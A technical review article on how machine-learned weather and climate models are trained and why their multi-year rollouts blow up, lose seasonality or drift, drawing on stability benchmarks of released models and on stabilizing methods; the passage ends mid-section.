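# Reliability of data-driven weather and climate models over multi-year rollouts and in a changing climate

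## How data-driven weather and climate models work

A data-driven weather model is a neural network trained on records of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. A physics-based model instead solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid that covers the globe, and approximates processes too small for the grid, especially clouds, with formulas that experts tune by hand. Since about 2022, learned models have matched or beaten physics-based ones on many standard scores for forecasts up to ten days, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. A learned model can also be run for simulated years or centuries as a climate model, but its training did little to prepare it for that use.

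### Learning one step

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by running a physics-based model through history and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The result has a value for every variable at every grid point, including places where nobody took measurements. ERA5 reaches back to 1940, but its quality is uneven. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) point out in *ACE2* that observations do not constrain its rainfall or radiation, and that both differ noticeably from satellite and weather station measurements.

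One moment of global weather is a large object. In GraphCast, the Google DeepMind model that Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe in *GraphCast*, it consists of 227 numbers (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, at 37 heights and at the surface) for each of 1,038,240 grid points, or about 236 million numbers in all. Training takes such a state from ERA5, say noon on some day in 1987, has the network produce a state for six hours later, compares that with what ERA5 holds for 18:00, and nudges the network's weights to shrink the difference. Decades of ERA5 supply the pairs. In the notation of *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), the network computes

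x(t + Δt) = N(x(t), b(t), θ)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, b the forcing, θ the weights and Δt usually six hours. Training looks for the θ that makes the average of ‖x(t + Δt) − N(x(t), b(t), θ)‖² over the record as small as possible. (GraphCast takes in two states, the current one and the one six hours before, which changes nothing essential.)

The forcing b is only an input. It always includes sunlight and, depending on the model, may include sea surface temperature (SST), sea ice and CO2 concentration. In most of these models, rainfall is only an output. The variables in x are both inputs and outputs, which makes an autoregressive rollout possible. The network's output for 18:00 becomes its input for predicting midnight, and this can be repeated for any number of steps. With six-hour steps, a year takes 4 × 365 = 1,460 steps. After the first step, the forcing is the only new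 external information the network receives.

Training covers only a small part of a long rollout. The loss function of ACE2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, spans two steps, or 12 hours. Watt-Meyer and colleagues then ran the model for 81 years, about 118,000 steps, and in a separate test for 1,000 years, about 1.46 million steps. Developers of weather models usually train somewhat further ahead. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) first trained ECMWF's network on single steps, then lengthened the rollout one step at a time to twelve steps, or three days, so that it learned to forecast from its own imperfect predictions. Training on much longer rollouts takes a lot of computation, because the training algorithm must trace each error back through every step.

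### Three families

Researchers have found three ways to produce long simulations from ERA5. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) allows all three in its intercomparison of data-driven models.

An emulator replaces the physics entirely. GraphCast, ECMWF's AIFS and Aurora are emulators for weather forecasting. Aurora, described in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), is first trained on a broad mix of Earth-system data, then trained again for each task, which takes less compute. ACE2 and the University of Washington's DLESyM are emulators for long runs, and they represent the atmosphere in much less detail. ACE2 divides it into eight layers on a one-degree grid. DLESyM has nine atmospheric variables per grid point, an order of magnitude fewer than the leading weather models.

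A hybrid model keeps the equations of motion and learns the rest. The main example is Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) present in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. Schematically,

dx/dt = D(x) + P(x, b, θ)

where D is a conventional solver for large-scale winds, temperature and moisture, and P is a neural network that supplies the effect of clouds, radiation and small-scale turbulence, one vertical column of air at a time. Earlier hybrids trained the network separately and then plugged it into the solver, where the two could interact badly and the run would drift or go unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the solver so that errors can pass backwards through it, and could therefore train P inside the running model, through hundreds of solver steps. The network typically updates its contribution every 30 simulated minutes, so a year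 of NeuralGCM calls on it about 17,500 times.

A generative model of the third kind produces each atmospheric state separately instead of stepping through time. NVIDIA's cBottle, described in *Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025), takes the monthly average SST, the day of the year and the time of day, and turns random noise into one complete, plausible state of the atmosphere, which is a sample from p(x | SST, date, hour). To imitate a simulation of 1940 to 2021, Brenowitz and colleagues drew an independent sample for every hour of those 82 years, which a cluster of machines could do in parallel. Because the samples are independent, errors cannot build up over time, but storms also do not move from one sample to the next. For the AIMIP comparison, the cBottle team made the noise vary smoothly from hour to hour, but Henn and colleagues note that this should not be expected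 to produce correct atmospheric dynamics.

ArchesWeatherGen, another model in the same comparison, also generates its output from noise, but it does not belong to this family because it produces one time step after another and can therefore fail in any of the ways a rollout can.

### Why a ten-year run is not a ten-year forecast

The atmosphere is chaotic. Two states that differ by less than any instrument could detect grow apart, first in small details and then in the position of whole storms, until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation* (Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit for predicting the exact state at roughly two weeks, a figure that dates from work in the 1960s. This limit applies to both learned and physics-based models.

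The statistics of weather have no such limit, because they depend on the angle of the sun, the temperature of the sea and the composition of the air, which change slowly or on a known schedule. July in Paris will be warmer than January regardless of last spring's weather. Watt-Meyer and colleagues showed how strong this control can be by running SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model, twice over the same decades with identical sea surface temperatures and CO2 but different starting weather. The day-to-day weather in the two runs soon diverged, but their yearly global mean temperatures agreed with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

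A multi-year run should therefore be judged by its climate rather than by whether it predicts the weather on a particular day. That climate includes regional mean temperatures, the seasonal cycle of the monsoon, year-to-year variability, the long-term trend and the behavior of storms. For example, one DLESyM simulation that starts in 2017 contains a violent winter storm off Newfoundland in January 3016. The simulation should be checked for whether such storms have the right structure and occur in the right season, about as often as they should.

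The loss function rewards accuracy over hours or days, and a network can improve on that score while its ten-year average gets worse. To address this, Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained ACE2 four times from different random starting weights, ran batches of five-year simulations from the candidates, and kept the version whose average climate had the smallest errors. Of the four they trained on SHiELD output, one followed the historical record much less well than the others, though all four had the same data and settings. Kochkov and colleagues consider their own multi-decade runs strong evidence for what they call a disputed hypothesis, that learning short-term weather is an effective way to tune a model for climate. They also acknowledge that processes with only a subtle effect over a few days, such as cloud feedbacks, will probably need some other kind of training.

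### What happens at the ocean surface

The ocean changes far more slowly than the air above it and strongly influences the air's climate, so the reliability of a multi-year rollout depends heavily on how the model treats sea surface temperature (SST).

The most common approach in long runs is to prescribe sea surface temperature (SST). In an AMIP run, named after an atmosphere model intercomparison that began in 1989, the modeller supplies observed SST and sea ice for each month of several decades, and the model simulates only the atmosphere. At each six-hour step, ACE2 overwrites the surface temperature of every grid cell that is mostly ocean with the prescribed value, which resets some 70 per cent of the planet's surface. Prescribing these values makes the task easier than simulating the whole climate system. The atmosphere cannot warm or cool the sea, and El Niño, the irregular warming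 of the tropical Pacific, occurs at the right times because it is in the input. Observed SST also contains traces of individual storms, since tropical cyclones churn up cold water in their wakes, and a network might in principle learn to place its cyclones over those wakes. Watt-Meyer and colleagues checked by forcing ACE2 with average SST for the time of year, which has no such traces, and got cyclones in much the same numbers and places.

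When an atmosphere model is coupled to an ocean model, prescribed sea surface temperature (SST) no longer keeps its climate from drifting. DLESyM alternates between two networks. The atmosphere network runs for four days with SST fixed, then the ocean network uses the averaged wind, pressure pattern and outgoing heat radiation from that period to predict the next SST. Cresswell-Clay and colleagues trained the two networks separately on observed data. They left air temperature out of the ocean network's inputs because air temperature over the sea mostly follows SST, and the network could easily have learned that it drives SST instead. The ocean model can also be physics-based. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) couples ACE2 to the full-depth ocean model NEMO, which returns sea and ice temperatures and ice cover. A coupled model can generate its own El Niño events, but its climate can also drift because an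 error in the atmosphere can warm the sea, which then affects the atmosphere in turn.

GraphCast and AIFS take no SST as input and have no ocean component, although AIFS does predict the temperature of the Earth's skin, including the sea surface. Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) write in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* that such models still benefit indirectly from the ocean's influence, because the ERA5 fields reflect it. That is mostly enough for ten days, as the sea barely changes in that time. Over years, nothing outside the network constrains the surface temperature. Hahner and colleagues have since built a version of AIFS that predicts the surface ocean, waves and sea ice together with the atmosphere, but it is intended for forecasts of days rather than decades.

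*DLESyM-Ocean* (2026) calls atmosphere-only networks unsuitable for studying internal variability, for seasonal forecasting and for long-term projection. This is right for any fluctuation that involves the ocean, but it seems too strong for the rest. For example, ACE2 with prescribed sea surface temperatures produces the month-long pulses of tropical rain known as the Madden-Julian Oscillation.

| Model | Family | Time step | Longest training rollout | Ocean surface | Described by |
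|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Emulator | 6 hours | 3 days | No SST input, no ocean model | Lam and colleagues |
| AIFS | Emulator | 6 hours | 3 days | No SST input, no ocean model | Moldovan and colleagues |
| ACE2 | Emulator | 6 hours | 12 hours | Prescribed SST | Watt-Meyer and colleagues |
| DLESyM | Emulator | 12 hours (two states per step) | 24 hours | Learned ocean model | Cresswell-Clay and colleagues |
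| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | About 30 minutes for the learned part | 5 days (3 in the versions for long runs) | Prescribed SST | Kochkov and colleagues |
| cBottle | Generative | None | None | Prescribed monthly SST | Brenowitz and colleagues |

### What the long runs are for

Data-driven models are attractive mostly because they are fast. ACE2 simulates about 1,500 years in a day on a single graphics processor, roughly a hundred times faster than SHiELD at the same resolution, using about one seven-hundredth of the energy. This speed lets a research group do hundreds of runs that differ only in their starting weather. Averaging the runs cancels internal variability and leaves the forced response, while examining them individually reveals rare events that a single run would miss. The models can also be used for seasonal outlooks, and Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Seasonal Prediction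 of Tropical Cyclone Activity*, tested NeuralGCM on past hurricane and typhoon seasons. For insurers and planners who want estimates of local risk, Brenowitz and colleagues can steer cBottle towards states with a tropical cyclone at a chosen location. The most ambitious use is projecting the weather in a climate that has warmed further.

Roughly speaking, the more ambitious the use, the less these models have been adopted. They are routine in weather forecasting. AIFS has been operational at ECMWF since 25 February 2025, and *Beyond Resolution* (2025) dates its 51-member ensemble to July of that year. For climate, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) reported in November, in *AI and climate modeling update*, that emulators are succeeding at tuning physics-based models, filling in between scenarios and enlarging ensembles. He would not yet call any of them a real climate model, chiefly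 because they have no proper response to CO2 or to most other forcings apart from SST. One partial exception is ACE2-SOM, which *GCMagicc v1* (2026) lists. It couples ACE2 to a simplified ocean and has learned the equilibrium climate at several prescribed CO2 levels, but no record of the real atmosphere contains those levels. William Collins of the University of East Anglia, whom Tandon (2026) interviewed for *Experts*, calls this the central challenge at the moment, because machine learning learns from data and there are none for the future climate.

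### Distribution shift

The general name for this difficulty is distribution shift, and it comes in two forms that are worth writing down. Let u stand for everything that goes into the network, the state x together with the forcing b, and let y be the state six hours later. The training data are draws from a joint distribution with two factors:

p_train(u, y) = p_train(u) · p_train(y | u)

The factor p_train(u) describes how often each input u occurs in the record, and p_train(y | u) describes the distribution of outcomes y that follow it. A shift occurs when either factor differs in the conditions where the model is used.

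Suppose p(u) changes but the physical law stays the same. Squared-error training pushes the network towards the average outcome E[y | u] where the record has plenty of examples. Where p_train(u) is close to zero, training barely constrains the output, which then depends on how the architecture extrapolates. An ocean that is 4 K warmer everywhere is one such input. Another is a familiar ocean paired with a CO2 concentration that did not occur with it in the record, since SST and CO2 rose together over the past 80 years. When Watt-Meyer and colleagues let SST rise as observed but held CO2 at its 1940 value of 307 parts per million, ACE2 lost much of its near-surface warming, mostly over land at high latitudes. In the real atmosphere, SST and sea ice alone should drive most of that warming.

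The factor p(y | u) can change as well, without any change in the laws of physics, if the model leaves something out. Let z be the variables that matter but never reach the network, such as aerosols or, in many models, CO2. Physics fixes p(y | u, z). The network can learn only an average over the values of z that went with each u in the record:

p_train(y | u) = ∫ p(y | u, z) · p_train(z | u) dz

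If the relationship between z and u changes in future, the learned relation will be wrong, even for inputs that are common in the record. For AIMIP, Henn and colleagues excluded CO2 as an input because a network can use a steadily rising number to identify the date, and so learn when particular events such as major El Niños occurred. But SST has a trend too, and a network without CO2 can include part of the greenhouse effect in its response to SST. That response is reliable only as long as greenhouse gas concentrations and SST keep rising together as they did in the record.

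A long rollout can change p(u) even if the climate doesn't change. After the first step, the state x comes from the network instead of ERA5, and small errors may move it to states that have never occurred in the real atmosphere. In *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, Köhler (2026) separates two tests that people often conflate: taking more steps than in training, and starting from states unlike the training data. In practice, taking more steps tends to lead to states unlike the training data.

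## How long rollouts fail

Each step of a rollout starts from the errors of the step before, so the state of a run after a year depends heavily on whether the network strengthens or weakens its earlier errors. Suppose a network strengthens some unrealistic pattern, such as a faint ripple over the North Pole, by 1% at every six-hour step. After a year, or 1,460 steps, the ripple is about two million (1.01¹⁴⁶⁰) times as strong. If the network weakens the ripple by 1% per step instead, less than a millionth of it remains. Nobody could tell the two networks apart after one step. Even after ten days, the ripple is only 1.5 times its original strength in the first network and two-thirds of its original strength in the second.

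New errors also arrive all the time. Suppose the network makes the air 0.001 K too warm at every step. If nothing removes the excess, it adds up to about 1.5 K in a year. If each step also removes 1% of whatever departure has built up, the excess levels off at 0.1 K, because 1% of 0.1 K is exactly the 0.001 K that each step adds. Let e(k) be the departure after k steps, ε the new error per step, and a the factor by which a step multiplies the departure it inherits. Then

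e(k + 1) = a · e(k) + ε, which gives e(k) = ε · (aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1)

or simply kε when a is exactly 1. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, derive the same formula for neural networks. A network treats some patterns differently from others, so for a they use the largest eigenvalue of its Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each output number responds to a small change in each input number. Training on single steps shrinks ε and leaves a to chance.

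Small differences in the growth factor *a* have large effects over long rollouts. With *a* = 1.001, a pattern quadruples in a year, which might pass unnoticed, but it grows by a factor of two million in ten years. A one-year run with no visible problems is therefore weak evidence that a model will remain stable for a decade.

The real atmosphere also amplifies small disturbances, and faster than in this example. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of the fastest-growing ones at 1.5 to 2 days, which means growth of roughly 10% per six-hour step. This growth is ordinary chaos, and it only turns one plausible weather map into another. A rollout fails when the network amplifies patterns that real weather does not contain. In the real atmosphere, friction wears down fine ripples, and air that is too warm radiates more heat to space.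 Because the atmosphere removes these patterns, ERA5 has few examples from which a network could learn to remove them.

Ainslie and colleagues tested their theory with 29 networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional model of chaos. Two of the networks predicted the next state directly. They amplified disturbances at about 500 times the equation's rate, and their forecasts were useless within tens to hundreds of steps. The other 27 estimated a rate of change and used a numerical integrator to step it forward. Their a was almost exactly 1, and their error at first grew only in proportion to the number of steps. Several of them still drifted over 100,000 steps, because a network with a = 1 accumulates errors without damping them. The theory assumes a time step so short that the state barely changes, whereas a storm can travel hundreds of kilometers in a six-hour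 step. The theory is a good guide to what can go wrong in a weather model, but its numbers should not be applied to one.

### Why the small scales go wrong first

Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, traced the instability of weather models to spectral bias, which Ainslie and colleagues still describe as a leading explanation. Any weather map can be broken down into waves, from ones that span the planet to ones a few grid cells long. The loss function, the mean squared error over the map, is the sum of the squared errors of these waves. The long waves have nearly all the variance. In the simplified two-layer atmosphere that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used as a test case, the longest have about a million times the power of the shortest. A network can therefore get the shortest waves completely wrong with almost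 no increase in its loss.

The way networks learn makes this worse. Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For a simple network with one hidden layer, the part of the gradient that comes from waves of wavenumber k (higher k means shorter waves) is roughly proportional to

A(k) · exp(−|πk/2w|)

where A(k) is the remaining error at that wavenumber and w is one of the network's weights. Early on, large errors in the long waves drive the learning. Once the network has fitted those, only the short waves are left. Their A(k) is small because the waves themselves are weak, the exponential factor is smaller still, and the weights practically stop changing. The atmosphere's steep spectrum isn't solely to blame, either. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), which gave the phenomenon its name, trained networks on sums of sine waves and found that they learned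 the slow oscillations first even when the fast ones were larger.

More training would not cure all of this, because a blurred forecast can score better than a sharp one. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain why. A forecast that puts a sharp little storm in the wrong place loses points twice, once for the storm missing from its true position and once for the storm where there is none. Take a target with variance 1 and a forecast with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the target. The expected squared error is

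σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest at σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast of realistic strength scores 1, which is exactly what a blank map would score, while a forecast at half strength scores 0.75. The short waves suffer most because they are the hardest to place. An error of 50 km leaves a wave 10,000 km long almost perfectly correlated with the truth, but reduces the correlation of a 200 km wave to zero.

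The effect on released models is large. GraphCast has a grid spacing of about 28 km, but Subich and colleagues estimate that it resolves weather only down to about 1,250 km. After they briefly retrained it with a loss function that does not reward blurring, that figure fell to 160 km. Garg and colleagues compared ten weather models and found that every one trained on mean squared error lost small-scale energy.

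Small-scale errors matter to a climate simulation because they spread to the large-scale flow. Eddies carry heat and momentum, and so help to shape the jet streams. Chattopadhyay and colleagues traced this in their two-layer atmosphere. The network got the small eddies of the lower layer wrong, so the simulated flow carried far too much heat toward the pole, which in turn increased the transport of momentum. After 100 to 200 simulated days, the average wind in the lower layer looked nothing like the true one. They expect a run to blow up when the errors leave the large-scale flow with too much energy, and to stay stable but become unrealistic when they leave it with too little. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, stepped forward 24 hours at a time, stayed stable for ten simulated years but produced strong average winds high above the equator, where there should be almost none.

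Calling spectral bias the universal cause of instability, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues do, seems too strong. In one of their own experiments, adding a loss term that penalized short-wave errors made the spectrum nearly perfect after one step, but the error then grew faster during the rollout than it had without the term. They also note that GraphCast's spectral error stays constant over time and that its instability may have another cause. In the toy system of Ainslie and colleagues, the small-scale error after many steps depended on how much of it each step added, with no sign that the network amplified small scales more than large ones. In the formula above, spectral bias explains a good part of ε, but whether the run survives also depends on a.

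### Eight released models, run for two years

The most detailed evidence on full-size weather models comes from Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*. They ran eight released models for two years each, or 2,920 six-hour steps, from 1 January 2024. They then repeated the runs from other dates between 2022 and 2024, for a total of ten start dates (five for one model, for lack of data). The models are Aurora, AIFS, GraphCast, DLESyM, Pangu-Weather, Fudan University's FuXi, and NVIDIA's FourCastNet and SFNO, which represents weather as waves on a sphere. The smallest, DLESyM, has 3.5 million adjustable weights in its atmosphere network, and the largest, FuXi, has 4.7 billion. Only DLESyM was designed for climate simulation.

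People had long spoken loosely of "instability" in such runs. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the word with three failures, each with a numerical test.

Lehmann and colleagues tested for *blow-up* using a variable's global maximum and minimum, smoothed over four days. They looked for the first 30-day window in which these values grew exponentially (a straight line fitted to their logarithm had to reach an R² of 0.9). To count as blow-up, the values also had to leave the ERA5 range for 1979 to 2020, widened by 20% on each side, within 120 days.

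*Loss of seasonality* is measured by comparing how far the simulated and real maps are from the average map for that date. The measure is the ratio of the global average of (û − c)² to that of (u − c)², where û is the prediction, u is the true state and c is the average for the date. To set the limit, Lehmann and colleagues shifted real ERA5 series by 30 days in either direction and took the highest resulting ratio. A model fails when its ratio stays above this limit for at least 15 days, so that its weather fits the date worse than real weather from a month earlier or later. A model with perfect seasons and a large constant bias would also fail, so the test covers slightly more than its name suggests.

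A rollout has *excess small-scale energy* if, for more than 30 days, its waves shorter than 400 km have more energy than such waves ever had in ERA5 between 1990 and 2019. The test only detects too much energy, so a model that blurs away all fine detail passes.

The table gives the average number of days to each failure for the temperature two meters above the ground and for the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa. That height is around 5.5 km, and maps of it are a standard way to show the large-scale flow. An entry of ">730" means no run failed.

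| Model | Blow-up, temperature | Blow-up, 500 hPa height | Loss of seasons, temperature | Loss of seasons, 500 hPa height | Excess small-scale energy, temperature | Excess small-scale energy, 500 hPa height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | >730 | >730 | >730 | >730 | >730 | >730 |
| DLESyM | >730 | >730 | >730 | >730 | >730 | 16 |
| SFNO | >730 | 706 | >730 | >730 | >730 | 106 |
| Pangu-Weather | >730 | >730 | 147 | 185 | >730 | >730 |
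| AIFS | 338 | 25 | 520 | 605 | 252 | 16 |
| GraphCast | 305 | 253 | 152 | 175 | 17 | 14 |
| FuXi | 3 | 121 | 101 | 142 | 12 | 5 |
| FourCastNet | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

FourCastNet and FuXi go wrong within days. GraphCast produces too much fine detail after two weeks, gets the seasons wrong after five months, and blows up after eight to ten months. This order fits the account of errors spreading from small scales to large. Lehmann and colleagues tracked the energy of the waves in GraphCast's forecasts and saw the excess begin at the shortest wavelengths and spread to intermediate ones. AIFS follows the same pattern more slowly. These results support the mechanism that Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed fairly well, although they suspected a different cause in GraphCast.

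AIFS blows up in 500 hPa height after 25 days but keeps its seasonal cycle for over a year and a half, because the runaway values are confined to a few points near the poles and hardly affect the global average. Pangu-Weather, by contrast, never blows up, but within months it settles into a single global state and stops changing. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to the model having no date input. They also tested the operational ensemble version of AIFS from one start date. It did much worse than the single forecast model, with temperature blowing up after 26 days.

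Even in Aurora, the most robust of the eight models, humidity at 100 hPa, some 16 km above the surface, departs from the seasonal cycle after about three months. SFNO's temperature at that height blew up in some of the ten runs. The tests also miss some failures, such as the visible artifacts in GraphCast's surface winds after 250 days, which are too local to register in the energy measure.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, ran Aurora and SFNO for two years from other start dates and also found both stable, though both lose energy at the shorter wavelengths, which places them among the models that blur. The newer FourCastNet 3 failed within two years in all 40 of their uncorrected runs. A growing mismatch between its predicted pressure and temperature fields gave early warning of the failures. Too little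 small-scale energy is a defect, but models can apparently remain stable with it, whereas too much often makes them fail. DLESyM and SFNO show that even an excess can be harmless if it stays at the small scales.

Passing all three tests does not show that a model simulates climate well. Lehmann and colleagues also ran Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM for ten years from the start of 2021 and counted unusually hot and cold days in five regions during the first four years. A day counts as hot if the region's highest temperature is in the top tenth for that time of year in ERA5, and as cold if the lowest is in the bottom tenth. The models had too few extreme days in 21 of 30 comparisons. In the western United States, ERA5 has 233 hot days, Aurora 166, SFNO 478 and DLESyM 16. In the Amazon, SFNO has 1,177 cold days out of 1,461, compared with 124 in ERA5, even though it never failed a test for surface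 temperature in the two-year runs.

### Noise, memorized weather and a false date

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether models amplify or damp unrealistic patterns by adding random noise to the starting weather, as large as the normal variation of each variable, and comparing the resulting rollout with one without added noise. In Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather, the difference between the two rollouts settled at a constant level. In GraphCast it grew exponentially from early on, and AIFS gave mixed results. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather, while Pangu-Weather removed it but produced unrealistic fields. The predictions of the two graph-based models, AIFS and GraphCast, never recovered.

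The difference between the noisy and the clean run shrinks at first, as the network removes the noise from its input, and then grows as the two runs develop different weather. The initial shrinking fits earlier findings that these models lack a butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. With noise ten times as strong, SFNO diverged but Aurora still recovered. When Lehmann and colleagues replaced Aurora's starting weather with a picture of a cat, it was producing plausible global temperatures within about 50 steps, or 12 days. Aurora did not recover from random values in its fixed maps of terrain, soil and coastlines, which a rollout never updates and so never corrects.

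The stable models damp patterns that do not occur in real weather, behaving as if a were below 1 for those patterns.

A model that turns an image of a cat into weather might be replaying weather it has memorized. To test this, Lehmann and colleagues started five Aurora rollouts from pure noise. At the surface, the spread between the runs was about as large as the variation in the training data. In the atmosphere above, it was about a third of that variation, so the runs were distinct but too alike. They then compared each state of a one-year rollout with the two most similar states in ERA5 within ten calendar days of the same date. A memorized state should be much closer to one match than to the other, so they set the threshold for memorization at a distance ratio of one half. The ratio stayed near 1 throughout for both Aurora and SFNO. This test would catch an exact replay but is less reliable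 for a loose one, because the two nearest matches might be consecutive states of the same historical weather, about equally far from a blurred copy of it. Together, the two tests make wholesale memorization unlikely.

The test with a false date is more troubling for climate use. Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the real weather of 1 January but labelled it 1 June. Within days, both models were following the June seasonal cycle. When the date was held fixed, the seasons disappeared and the run settled into an unchanging state. Real land and sea would need weeks to months to catch up with a sudden change of season, so the models seem to have learned what the weather looks like on a given date and to pull the state toward it, rather than deriving summer from the sun's gradual heating of the surface. That pull comes from the climate of the training years, and it is probably a large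 part of why the models' long runs stay stable.

### What retraining changed

Released models differ in nearly everything, so comparing them cannot isolate causes. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of the two most stable models, an Aurora with 113 million weights and an SFNO with 97 million, on ERA5 for 1979 to 2019. They changed one design choice at a time and ran each resulting model for four years from 2021. The unaltered small models were stable and kept a seasonal cycle, apart from problems near 100 hPa.

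Many design choices that researchers had thought kept models stable turned out to matter little. Aurora remained stable with a different normalization method, with different attention settings, with three atmospheric levels instead of 13, and without maps of terrain and coastlines. SFNO did not blow up even with the finest internal grid that the data allow, although other researchers had attributed its stability to its coarse internal grid, which discards the shortest waves. Removing Aurora's date input left it stable but without seasons, like Pangu-Weather.

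Resolution was another possible cause of instability, since climate emulators mostly use coarse grids and weather models fine ones. Lehmann and colleagues trained the small Aurora at 0.25 and 1.5 degrees, with steps of six and 24 hours, and all four combinations ran stably for four years. The fine-grid versions accumulated too much small-scale energy, and the 1.5-degree version with 24-hour steps had the most accurate seasonal cycle. Coarse grids and long steps therefore seem to improve realism but not to be necessary for stability.

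A version of Aurora cut down to 21 million weights lost its realistic seasonal cycle, mostly because its layers were narrower. A version with fewer layers of the original width still had a good seasonal cycle at the surface after four years, while one with all the layers at half the width lost it in 67 days. These results don't set a minimum size for all models, because DLESyM keeps its seasonal cycle with 3.5 million weights, though it predicts far fewer variables on a much coarser grid.

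The choice of target had opposite effects in the two models. A network can learn to output the next state (an absolute target) or the change to add to the current state (a residual target). With a residual target, the small Aurora blew up after 72 days, while SFNO became more accurate, both over one step and in its seasonal cycle. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that SFNO may work with a residual target because a direct connection from its input to its output gives it the current state anyway. GraphCast and AIFS predict changes, which might help explain why they fail, but nobody has retrained them to check.

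Aurora's blow-up seems to contradict Ainslie and colleagues, who found that networks that predict a rate of change are far more stable. The error-feedback formula offers a possible explanation. A network that outputs only changes keeps whatever is in the current state unless it subtracts it, so an unrealistic ripple carries over from step to step and *a* stays near 1. That is much better than the direct networks in the toy system, where *a* was well above 1. But a model that outputs the whole next state, such as the ordinary Aurora, can remove a ripple simply by not reproducing it, so *a* can fall below 1 more easily. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and it can't be complete, because SFNO did better with a residual target.

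### Choosing a model by its short-range skill

The most instructive retraining experiment removed skip connections, which are shortcuts that pass data from an early layer of a network straight to a late one. Aurora has two in its interior, and SFNO has one from input to output. Lehmann and colleagues trained both models without them. In long runs, SFNO's surface temperature lost its seasonal cycle after 78 days and Aurora's after eight. The one-step loss was only about 5% worse in SFNO and 11% worse in Aurora, so both would look only slightly weaker in a table of forecast scores.

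Within a single training run, too, the small Auroras' one-step error was only moderately correlated with the error in their four-year seasonal cycle. The one-step error fell steadily, while the seasonal error tended to fall but sometimes jumped between one saved version and the next. The full Aurora, which has 1.3 billion weights and far more training, made better forecasts than the small models, but its seasonal accuracy was no better.

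Chance in training can matter as much as design. In *Exploring Design Choices for Autoregressive Deep Learning Climate Models*, Gallusser, Hentschel and colleagues (2025) trained three architectures, FourCastNet, SFNO and ClimaX, in 162 configurations on a very coarse 5.6-degree grid. They trained each configuration ten times from different random starting weights and ran each trained model for ten simulated years. Every architecture could produce stable runs with an average climate close to the real one. But in some configurations, most of the ten copies did well while others became severely unstable, even though their one-step accuracy was no worse. Some configurations were stable with eight weather variables but failed with 33, while ClimaX tended to show the opposite pattern.

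Lehmann and colleagues lean toward the view that a model's architecture determines whether it blows up, because no saved version of their two baseline models did. Gallusser and colleagues' evidence on this point is stronger, despite their coarse grid, because they repeated the training many times and saw all three architectures break down.

So short-range skill can rule out a bad model, but it is a very poor guide to which of several good ones will last. A one-step score measures ε, and a ten-day score adds information from only 40 steps about a. A model that leads by 5% on either score could easily be the one that fails. The only dependable check at present is to run the candidates from several starting dates and with several training seeds, for a long time and preferably for as long as the intended use requires.

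Some developers already select models this way. For ACE2, Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran eight five-year simulations after every pass through the training data. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes a procedure that combines one-step loss with long-term bias for a later model in the same family. The developers pick the version with the lowest one-step loss after 150 passes, train it for 20 more on longer rollouts, and keep whichever of those 20 versions has the smallest long-term bias. At ACE2's speed, eight five-year runs take about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so developers of models that size have little reason to skip them.

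## Methods that keep long rollouts stable

Testing every candidate in a long run helps only if at least one passes. To make that more likely, developers have changed the model's design, its training, the state it uses as input for the next step and, most recently, its weights after training. In the feedback formula, a method can reduce ε, the new error per step, or *a*, the factor by which a step multiplies old errors.

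### Emulators built for climate

Watt-Meyer and colleagues built ACE2 to simulate a realistic average climate rather than to make the best ten-day forecast. They report that its five-day temperature forecasts lag in accuracy about half a day behind those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and roughly another day behind GraphCast's. A coarse grid seems to reduce the accuracy of the average climate only slightly. A four-degree version trained on SHiELD output with the same settings had only slightly larger errors in ten-year average temperature and rainfall than the one-degree version.

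A network on any grid can still create air out of nothing. Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so its global average should change only as water enters and leaves the atmosphere. In the first version of ACE it drifted. That version's global water budget also failed to balance, by up to 0.1 mm per day at individual steps. ACE2 therefore passes every prediction through a corrector, which first sets negative humidity, rainfall and radiation to zero and then fixes the mass of dry air:

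pₛ′ = pₛ − ⟨p_dry(t) − p_dry(t − Δt)⟩

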